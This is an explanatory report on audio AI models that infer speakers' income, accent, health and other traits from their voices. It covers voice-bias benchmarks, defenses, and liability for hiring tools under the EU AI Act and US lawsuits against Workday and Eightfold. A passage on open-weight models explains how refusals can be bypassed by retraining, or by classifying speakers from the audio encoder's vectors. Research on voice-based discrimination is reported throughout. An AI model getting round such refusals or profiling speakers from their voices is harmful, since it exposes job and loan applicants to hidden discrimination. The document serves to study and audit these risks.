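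The team tested Gifts on two collections of recordings. The first contains 80 invented people with at least six clips each. To create them, experts searched public recordings for sounds that suggested a particular job, income or marital status, and the team randomly combined these sounds with real voices. The second contains 40 characters from six American television dramas that premiered after September 2024, so most of the models couldn't have learned the plots in training.

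These are the scores out of 100 for the invented people, for each model alone and for the two combined in Gifts:

| Attribute | Claude, text only | Gemini, audio | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 23.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| Health | 45.4 | 78.6 | 97.8 |
| Sex | 73.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Age | 79.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 |
| Education | 82.7 | 82.4 | 86.7 |
| Personality | 67.3 | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Social class | 81.9 | 80.6 | 89.2 |
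| Occupation | 76.9 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Income | 83.5 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| Social preferences | 69.6 | 64.9 | 78.7 |
| Habits | 72.1 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Marital status | 79.1 | 66.0 | 95.7 |
| Average | 69.6 | 76.9 | 86.7 |

Hearing the recording helped a lot with accent, health and sex, and somewhat with age. For the other eight attributes, Claude did at least as well as Gemini while working only from text. That text described background sounds as well as speech, and some clips contained no speech. The results for income and occupation therefore probably depend more on what people said and did than on how their voices sounded.

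All five steps contributed. The average fell most, to 79.5, when the team removed the true-or-false questions.

### Why the scores look so high

The scores reflect how close each guess was to the label, so they aren't simple percentages of correct answers. Income has five levels, and a guess close to the right one earns partial credit. If a guess loses a quarter of the credit for each level it is off, a program that always answered "middle income" would score 70 on people spread evenly across the levels. For personality, another Claude model judged how similar the guess was to the label.

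The larger problem is that the people are invented, so there is no real income to check an answer against. If an expert chose the sounds of a golf club to represent wealth, a model that associates golf with wealth gets the answer right. A high score means that Gifts associates the same sounds with wealth or marriage as the experts do. It doesn't show that those associations hold for real people.

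The team also had 50 volunteers profile three of the invented people. The volunteers averaged 67 points in 35 minutes, and Gifts averaged 90 in eight minutes. Three invented people are a very small test, though. None of the volunteers described themselves as native English speakers, which may explain why they scored only 31 on accents.

Two defenses reduced the scores. In the first, the team gave the models examples with deliberately wrong labels, and Gifts' average fell to 58 for the invented people and 56 for the television characters. Only whoever runs the model can add these examples, so a snooper with a downloaded model could leave them out. The second mixed speech-like noise into the recording and cut the averages to 46 and 44, but the noise also keeps people from reliably making out the words. It might protect someone from a hidden microphone, but it wouldn't help an applicant who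 wants the employer to hear the answer.

### From television characters to real speakers

The television characters at least have consistent biographies. Gifts outscored every other method on all twelve attributes, and on extracts from two of the dramas it scored 92.5 for age, 98.5 for accent and 62.8 for personality.

These results are a poor guide to real speakers. Scriptwriters have an hour to establish that a character is a rich, divorced surgeon, so they put clues in the dialogue that real surgeons rarely give. Actors exaggerate, and directors cast people who sound the part. The three experts who labeled the characters had watched the entire series and seen the characters' clothes and houses, but their labels still describe fictional people. The actor who plays the surgeon has a different income and education, so a model that correctly inferred the actor's background from the voice would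 be marked wrong.

HearSay instead used 22,064 clips of real people, mostly from public lectures, and took most of the labels from official biographies and public records. Nine openly available models identified the speaker's sex correctly 93% of the time on average, but averaged only 31% for age, 26% for accent and 15% for education. Individual models did much better on some traits. Qwen3-Omni-Flash got 61% for income and 58% for education, but an employer couldn't know in advance which model would do best on its own applicants.

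The VoxSafeBench team repeated five of the HearSay tests with eight models or versions of models, some of them newer:

| Trait | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Pro | Best result of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Weight | 25% | 42% | 42% |
| Income | 33% | 46% | 52% |
| Social class | 33% | 27% | 51% |
| Health | 50% | 43% | 49% |

No model did better than guessing on health, where Gifts had scored almost 98. The invented people's illnesses included Parkinson's disease and the speech disorder dysarthria, which can both be easy to hear. Some of the patients' voices also came from separate research collections, so a model might have recognized the recording conditions instead of the illness.

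The figures for random guessing assume equal-sized groups, which may be wrong. Qwen3-Omni was right about social class only 1.4% of the time, while giving every speaker the same answer would be right a third of the time if the three groups were equal. Either the groups were unequal or many of the model's answers matched none of the categories. If the groups were unequal, a model could also beat 33% on income by favoring the most common answer.

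HearSay also tested models on transcripts alone to separate the effect of words from that of sound. Accuracy fell below chance for most traits, so the useful information was probably in the sound. But the sound depends on the microphone and the room as well as the voice. A lecture at a rich university may have a cleaner recording, and a model could use that to guess the speaker's income, much as a lender's software could pick up the quality of a borrower's phone.

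The team also tested the models on empty audio. Some weaker models, such as Kimi-Audio, gave nearly the same mix of answers with and without a voice, particularly for income, so their guesses depended little on the voice.

### Narrowing down who is speaking

Even unreliable guesses about a speaker's traits can help identify that person, as Rahman and colleagues found with celebrities' voices. The inferred traits singled out 32% of the 72 speakers, compared with 39% for the true traits, so the classifiers' mistakes gave them little protection. The median speaker shared an inferred profile with only two others.

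An audio model's guesses about a speaker's traits could be combined, as the outputs of small classifiers for each trait have been. Suppose a company invites 72 employees to record complaints without giving their names. A manager who inferred a complainant's sex, age band and accent might be left with two or three candidates, and the content of the complaint could show which of them it was.

In a large population, four traits are much less revealing. Two sexes, three age bands, 29 accents and six professions allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 profiles. In a city of a million people, each profile would fit about 960 people on average. A unique profile may also be wrong, and would then match the wrong person or nobody.

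An attacker trying to identify a speaker can partly compensate for errors in the inferred profile by comparing it with profiles inferred from other recordings. Rahman and colleagues inferred a profile from one unnamed utterance and searched for a match among profiles inferred from named recordings. This worked better than matching the profile to people's true traits, apparently because the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes about the same voice.

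Disguising the voice did not reliably protect speakers. Four anonymization programs reduced accuracy at inferring a speaker's sex from 99% to between 47% and 80%. But speakers didn't consistently become harder to single out, and some attacks on disguised speech worked as well as attacks on the original recordings.

### The same words in different voices

Researchers use perturbation tests, like the one on Retorio, to find out whether a speaker's voice changes a model's answer without the answer mentioning it. They give the model the same words in different voices.

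Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, used 1,370 recordings, some real and some synthetic, in which men and women of similar age and accent said the same everyday things. Eight models had to choose which of two terms best described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". The team measured bias as

log [(M<sub>m</sub> × F<sub>f</sub>) / (F<sub>m</sub> × M<sub>f</sub>)]

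M and F count the answers about male and female speakers, and the small letter shows whether the model chose the stereotypically male or female term. A score of zero means the speaker's sex made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores, 0.63 for jobs and 0.34 for adjectives such as "logical" and "emotional". A model would score 0.63, for example, if it chose the stereotypically male job for 50% of women and 65% of men.

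Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias. Llama-Omni and Voxtral were also bad at telling men from women, so their results are weak evidence of fairness. The models that recognized a speaker's sex more accurately tended to show more bias.

Voices usually had a stronger effect than names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for jobs was 0.63 with voices, but 0.23 when it received the words as text with a typically male or female name in front. An auditor who only swapped the names on written applications would therefore underestimate the problem, as Törnberg found with written dialect.

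Pitch caused at least part of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female job for 50% of the lowest-pitched eighth of voices and 68% of the highest-pitched eighth. In the adjective test, the difference between the two groups disappeared in all the models tested when the team artificially lowered the highest voices. Using this as a remedy would mean making women sound more like men. The experiment can't show how often a real applicant would lose a job, because it forced models to label strangers who weren't applying for anything.

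### Choosing between identical candidates

VoxSafeBench tested something closer to a hiring decision. Two voices read the same qualifications, and the model had to choose the speaker more suitable for a job such as chief architect. Each question was asked twice, with the speakers in the opposite order the second time, to cancel out any preference for the first or second voice. Similar tests covered competence, criminality and social status.

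The net bias score is the percentage of answers that follow a stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. If 60% follow it, 10% go against it and 30% are neutral, the score is +50. These are the scores for questions in English:

| Judgment and what differed | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs held mostly by women: male or female voice | +1.0 | +44.8 | +52.4 |
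| Jobs held mostly by men: male or female voice | +3.4 | +38.7 | +11.1 |
| Competence: calm or emotional voice | +2.3 | +42.3 | +35.8 |
| Criminality: native or non-native accent | +3.6 | +15.2 | +7.8 |
| Social status: quiet or noisy background | −4.1 | +44.1 | +25.3 |

All the scores differed significantly from zero except Gemini 3 Pro's score for accent and all of GPT-4o-Audio's scores. The effect of background noise resembles that of the bookshelf in the Retorio example, since neither the noise nor the bookshelf is part of the person.

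A model can score near zero without treating the candidates as equal. On the occupational questions, GPT-4o-Audio stayed neutral only 9% of the time. Otherwise it picked one of two identical people, but it didn't consistently favor men or women.

The prompt inflated the measured bias because it called for a choice without offering a neutral answer. When the testers added one, neutral answers rose from 2.8% to 14.3% on average, and the average bias score fell from 14.5 to 8.9. Using synthetic speech affected the results less. Recordings by three people gave a bias score of 11.5, close to the 14.0 for synthetic versions of the same tests.

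The language of the question mattered too. With the same audio, Gemini 3 Pro's score for competence was +35.8 in English and −41.4 in Chinese, so the model favored the calm speaker in one language and the emotional speaker in the other. An employer can't assume that the results of an audit in English apply when the model is questioned in Chinese.

*The Model Hears You* tested GPT-4o with 23 female and 20 male synthetic voices. The strongest sex bias appeared in a hiring task in which every voice said, "I am looking for a software engineer position." But the researchers had told the model to follow a salary guideline that discriminated by sex, so the result shows that it could carry out such an instruction from the voice alone, not that it would discriminate unprompted. The bias was weaker when the model advised people whether to become a carpenter or a housekeeper, and very faint when it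 judged whether a student sounded confident.

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) extends the method to interviews with several turns, because a preference missing from a model's first answer may appear in a later one.

### Accents and advice

A speaker's accent can also affect how helpful a model's answers are. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to make the same requests in six English accents, each in a male- and a female-sounding voice. Across 2,880 interactions with three models, speakers with Eastern European accents got less helpful answers, especially when the voice sounded female. The answers remained polite, so a user might never notice the difference.

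*VIBE* (2026) tested 12 models on five open-ended tasks with recordings of real speakers. Accent significantly changed the mix of answers in 38 of the 60 combinations of model and task. None of the five results for Gemini was significant. But on one task, Gemini's measured accent effect was the second largest of the 12, so it may have missed significance because the data were noisy, not because the effect was small.

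Accent seems to matter less when a question has a right answer. In one set of multiple-choice results from *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), accuracy stayed between 78.75% and 80.5% for men and women with American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the options changed accuracy by up to 5.25 points, more than any change of voice did. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found mostly similar bias scores for American and British accents in two models. Both accents have high status, so the comparison wouldn't reveal much about how the models treat immigrants.

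No published experiment appears to have tested whether a voice changes a model's decision about a loan. A lender could adapt the design of *MedVoiceBias* (2025), which asks six models whether a patient needs surgery and gives them the patient's details as either speech or a transcript. The lender would submit the same application in several voices and as text. If the decisions varied only when the application was spoken, the voice would be responsible.

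### Traits with and without a right answer

Audio models are good at much the same things as earlier purpose-built tools. The better ones nearly always recognize a speaker's sex. In the VoxSafeBench tests, the stronger models distinguished native from non-native accents 80% to 90% of the time. The best model placed speakers in the correct one of three age groups 76% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

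Naming a particular accent is harder. In a pilot by the Gifts team, no model got more than 41% right across 23 accents. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered American, Canadian, Indian, British, Irish or Australian, so it would probably mislabel most Nigerian borrowers. Newer models may do better.

The harder traits, such as personality, remain hard to infer because there is still no good standard of truth for them. The pilot used actors' performances of emotions such as anger and calm as a substitute for personality, and Qwen2-Audio scored 90.5%. That score measures how well the model recognizes acted emotion, and an actor who plays anger well may be easygoing. The main experiment used experts' labels for invented or fictional people. Retorio's assessors at least judged real people, although they too knew only how someone came across in a short clip.

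When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o misjudged people's income or social class, they guessed too high more than 90% of the time. A lender relying on these guesses might approve loans that borrowers couldn't afford.

Gifts ran its main tests three times, and its average score varied by only about 1.3 points. This suggests that the method is fairly consistent on the same recordings, but it doesn't show that someone would get the same personality label from recordings made a month later.

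None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell if a speaker is honest or will repay a loan. A test of honesty would need evidence of who had lied, like the urine samples from the Oklahoma jail. To test predictions of repayment, researchers would need recordings of loan applicants and records of who repaid. Lendsqr was collecting both in Nigeria but doesn't appear to have published any results.

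## Who answers for speaker profiling by a general-purpose model

Developers can train an audio model to refuse to answer questions about a speaker's traits. If the model answers them anyway, or if the speaker's voice affects its answers to other questions, up to three companies may share responsibility: the model's developer, the company that built a hiring product on it, and the employer.

### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse

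OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that takes in speech directly, separates two kinds of inference about a speaker. "Ungrounded inference" is a conclusion that the audio alone couldn't support, such as how intelligent someone is. "Sensitive trait attribution" is one that it plausibly could, such as what accent they have. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for the first kind and to hedge its answers to requests for the second, for example by saying that someone sounds British.

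OpenAI then found that an early version of the model responded correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%, so the released version still got about one in six requests wrong. These figures combine both kinds of question, so they don't show whether the remaining mistakes were guesses about people's intelligence or needless refusals to describe an accent.

For *The Model Hears You*, outside researchers tested some of these refusals by asking GPT-4o for the gender of a student accused of breaking a dress code and of an enthusiastic rock climber. They used three plainly worded prompts and 43 synthetic voices, and the model refused all 258 requests. Training had stopped it from stating the speaker's gender, but the same team found that it would still use gender, judged by how the voice sounded, to apply a discriminatory salary guideline.

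*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) covers many more tasks. GPT-4o tended to refuse to classify speakers by age. When asked whether two clips came from the same person, it refused much more often on some datasets than on others, perhaps because the wording of the instructions or the sound quality differed. The researchers treated detecting sarcasm and sentiment in speech as ordinary language tasks, which they assumed raised no safety concerns. But an EU employer that asked for the "sentiment" of a recorded interview could be breaking the ban on inferring emotions at work if the model used the applicant's tone of voice.

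These results are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times. No comparable outside test of refusals by its latest models appears to be public. Google's Gemini 3 Pro doesn't seem to have been very strict about refusing. In the VoxSafeBench tests it correctly identified the income level of 46% of speakers, so it must have answered at least that share of the questions.

### What the usage policies forbid

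Developers also restrict their customers by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. They also prohibited inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's policy at that time had similar rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorization (sorting people by physical or behavioral characteristics). Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited using biometrics without legally required consent. It also required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment and insurance. Companies revise these policies often, so an employer needs to check the current version.

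A developer can suspend a customer for breaking the rules in their contract, but only if it notices. The developer is more likely to notice a request to detect nervousness than a request to rank applicants, even if nervous applicants end up at the bottom either way. The applicants aren't parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it.

### Models that anyone can download

These controls are weakest for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see the requests or cut off a user. If the model refuses to guess a speaker's income, the user can retrain it on examples in which it answers.

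A user can also avoid the refusals without retraining the model, by bypassing the part that learned to refuse. The audio encoder turns the voice into vectors, and a small classifier can estimate the speaker's sex or accent from those vectors, much as Rahman and colleagues did with voice embeddings.

Releasing a model as free and open-source doesn't exempt anyone from the EU's ban or its high-risk rules, although it relieves some model developers of part of their paperwork. To enforce them, a regulator would still have to find out that an employer was running such a model on its own machines.

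### Taking the voice out first

An employer can avoid depending on a model's refusals by limiting what the model receives.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing first and sending only the text | Pitch, loudness, tone and most of the accent | Word choice, grammar, personal details the speaker mentions, and transcription errors |
| Anonymizing the voice | Some of the qualities that identify a speaker | The words, often the rhythm and accent, and sometimes enough to infer the speaker's sex |
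| Processing the recording on the speaker's device | The need to send the recording to another company | Everything in the recording, for whatever software runs on the device |

Transcription removes the most information about the voice, but its errors can hurt deaf applicants. Anonymization keeps the interview audible but didn't reliably protect speakers in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

Processing a recording on the device protects it from leaks and reuse, but doesn't limit what the software infers about the speaker. A phone could calculate an "enthusiasm" score and send only that number to the employer, who could still reject the applicant because of it.

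A better arrangement for hiring would combine two of the methods. The applicant's device would transcribe the answers, the applicant would correct the mistakes, and only the corrected text would go to the model. However, the applicant could improve an answer while pretending to correct it. The employer could have a person check suspicious changes against the recording, but it would then have to store the applicant's voice.

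### Ranking interviews under the EU AI Act

Suppose a French company has 500 recorded interviews for jobs in a call center. It uses a hiring product that another company built on a general-purpose audio model, and a recruiter types, "Rank these applicants." The AI Act divides the duties among the three companies:

| Company | Role under the act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do |
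| Seller of the hiring product | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data for bias, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and design for human oversight |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and inform applicants |

The high-risk duties of the seller and the employer start in December 2027. The seller has the most to do, because it chose to turn a general model into a hiring tool. But it may know little about the recordings the developer used for training, so it depends on the developer's documentation.

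If the recruiter uploads the interviews to a general chatbot instead, there is no seller. The act treats a company as the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. It's debatable whether typing a request changes the intended purpose. If it does, the employer takes on the duties a seller would have had, which few employers could meet.

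The chatbot's developer would have to help with documents and technical access unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore shift much of the burden to the employer, even if the recruiter hasn't read it.

The ban on inferring emotions plainly applies if the recruiter asks who sounds enthusiastic. A request to "rank these applicants" is harder, because the act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, and the purpose here is to rank people. A model that favors calm speakers, as Gemini 3 Pro did in VoxSafeBench's English test of competence, could rank nervous applicants lower even if nobody asked about nerves and the answer didn't mention them. The ban probably wouldn't cover that ranking. Saint Cyr's lie detector claim against JPMorgan also failed because of a test based on purpose.

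The high-risk rules are more useful here, because they cover recruitment software whatever it infers. To test for bias properly, the seller would have to submit the same answers in different voices, including calm and nervous ones. Under European discrimination law, a ranking that put women at a disadvantage without good justification could be unlawful even if nobody intended it. But people who are merely nervous aren't a protected group.

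### Workday as the employer's agent

American law has no general equivalent of the roles defined in the AI Act, so applicants have tried to hold software vendors liable under older laws. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. The case concerns written applications and tests, but his main argument could also apply to a company that ranks recorded interviews.

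Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract work he was already doing at the same company.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was neither because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed over part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, to Workday's software (Lin, 2024). It made no difference that software did this instead of a person. Lin did reject the theory that Workday was an employment agency,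 because Mobley hadn't sufficiently alleged that it found workers for employers. The ACLU makes both arguments about HireVue in D.K.'s case, but this ruling supports only the argument that HireVue is an agent.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers using it don't. If the law didn't cover agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't have intended it and the law wouldn't apply to the vendor.

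The vendor of an audio model might not know either, so its customers could sort applicants by accent without anyone intending it. A claim of intentional discrimination would then fail. Mobley's claim of that kind failed because he hadn't shown that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His remaining federal claims rely on disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Mills reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) that the Justice Department attacked the EEOC's guidelines on that doctrine in a June 2026 memo, and that 14 state attorneys general responded in September by defending it. The memo doesn't bind the court.

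Under Lin's distinction, the maker of an ordinary spreadsheet isn't an employer's agent if the employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in the decision. Strydom (2026) notes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that Lin applied the same distinction in May 2025, when she let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. The group includes people whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, but not those screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

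Applying this distinction to the interviews would cover part of what the EU's ban misses. A recruiter who tells the model to reject anyone who hesitates is using the employer's own criterion. But if the recruiter types only "Rank these applicants" and the model marks people down for hesitating, the criterion comes from the software, and the seller bears more responsibility.

The developer of the underlying model is further removed from the hiring decision. It may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring, and it may have forbidden this. But a model that chooses between applicants does much more than a spreadsheet does. No court appears to have decided whether the developer of a general-purpose model could be an employer's agent.

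### Workday's defense and the missing evidence

In the latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin let the claims under California law proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also headquartered in California, so the ruling could matter to them if a court ever treated one of them as an employer's agent.

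Lin also let one applicant argue that the software penalized signs of illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as another example. A slow or breathless voice could be a similar sign in a recorded interview.

Workday calls the claims false. It told the press that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The second point is a limited defense against a claim about stand-ins for those traits, because a program that doesn't use age can still mark down everyone who graduated before 1995.

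On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. This is a serious objection, since someone the software never assessed can't have lost a job because of it.

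A weaker argument is Workday's point that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications fail anyway. If employers turned down 95% of older applicants without the feature and 97% with it, almost everyone would report the same experience at both kinds of employer, even though the chance of success would be 3% instead of 5%.

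Rejection rates by age would be much better evidence, but the applicants don't have them. Workday says the applicants' expert didn't analyze age because the data they had obtained didn't include it. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In July, Strydom reports, the court found that Workday didn't have possession of its customers' applicant data, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar the company from freely accessing.

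A company that sells interview rankings could be in the same position. It could truthfully say that the employers hold the recordings, and it could keep its own tests of different voices confidential. An applicant would then have little to analyze. On March 9, 2027, Lin is due to hear the applicants' request to sue as a class and Workday's request to break up the age group. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

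### Eightfold's scores as consumer reports

Erin Kistler and other applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in January 2026 on a different legal theory, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 law that regulates credit reports and background checks. According to the complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the software predicts how well applicants fit a job and labels them, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert".

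A consumer report is, roughly, information that a consumer reporting agency supplies about someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or personal characteristics, for use in decisions such as hiring. Before getting such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and obtain written permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The applicant can also dispute mistakes with the agency. The plaintiffs say they had no chance to find and correct errors in what Eightfold compiled about them.

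As with BIPA, the applicants would be suing over a missing procedure, so Kistler doesn't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. The National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, so a class of 100,000 people could claim at least $10 million.

Eightfold argues that it doesn't supply reports. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying it makes software employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Eightfold collects data from social media and other online sources. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses only data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided.

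The source of the data matters because an agency under the FCRA gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In 2015 a magistrate judge in the same federal district decided that LinkedIn's reference searches, which helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues, weren't consumer reports (described by the law firm Mintz, 2015). That decision helps Eightfold, but LinkedIn showed information its members had posted for others to see, while Eightfold adds its own prediction. No ruling on Eightfold's request appears to be public, and Mills still treated the question as open in October 2026.

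A win for Kistler could let applicants find out how voice software had scored them. Someone who received the report could point out that the software had transcribed "private" as "pirate", but would find it much harder to dispute a low score for warmth.

Even then, the theory would fit some interview software poorly. A seller that bases its scores only on the recording an employer sends it could make Eightfold's argument more convincingly than Eightfold can. And if the employer downloads an open-weight model and ranks the 500 interviews on its own computers, no outside company has supplied a report or taken over part of the hiring. The employer would be the obvious company to sue for discrimination, but applicants might never learn that it had used a model.
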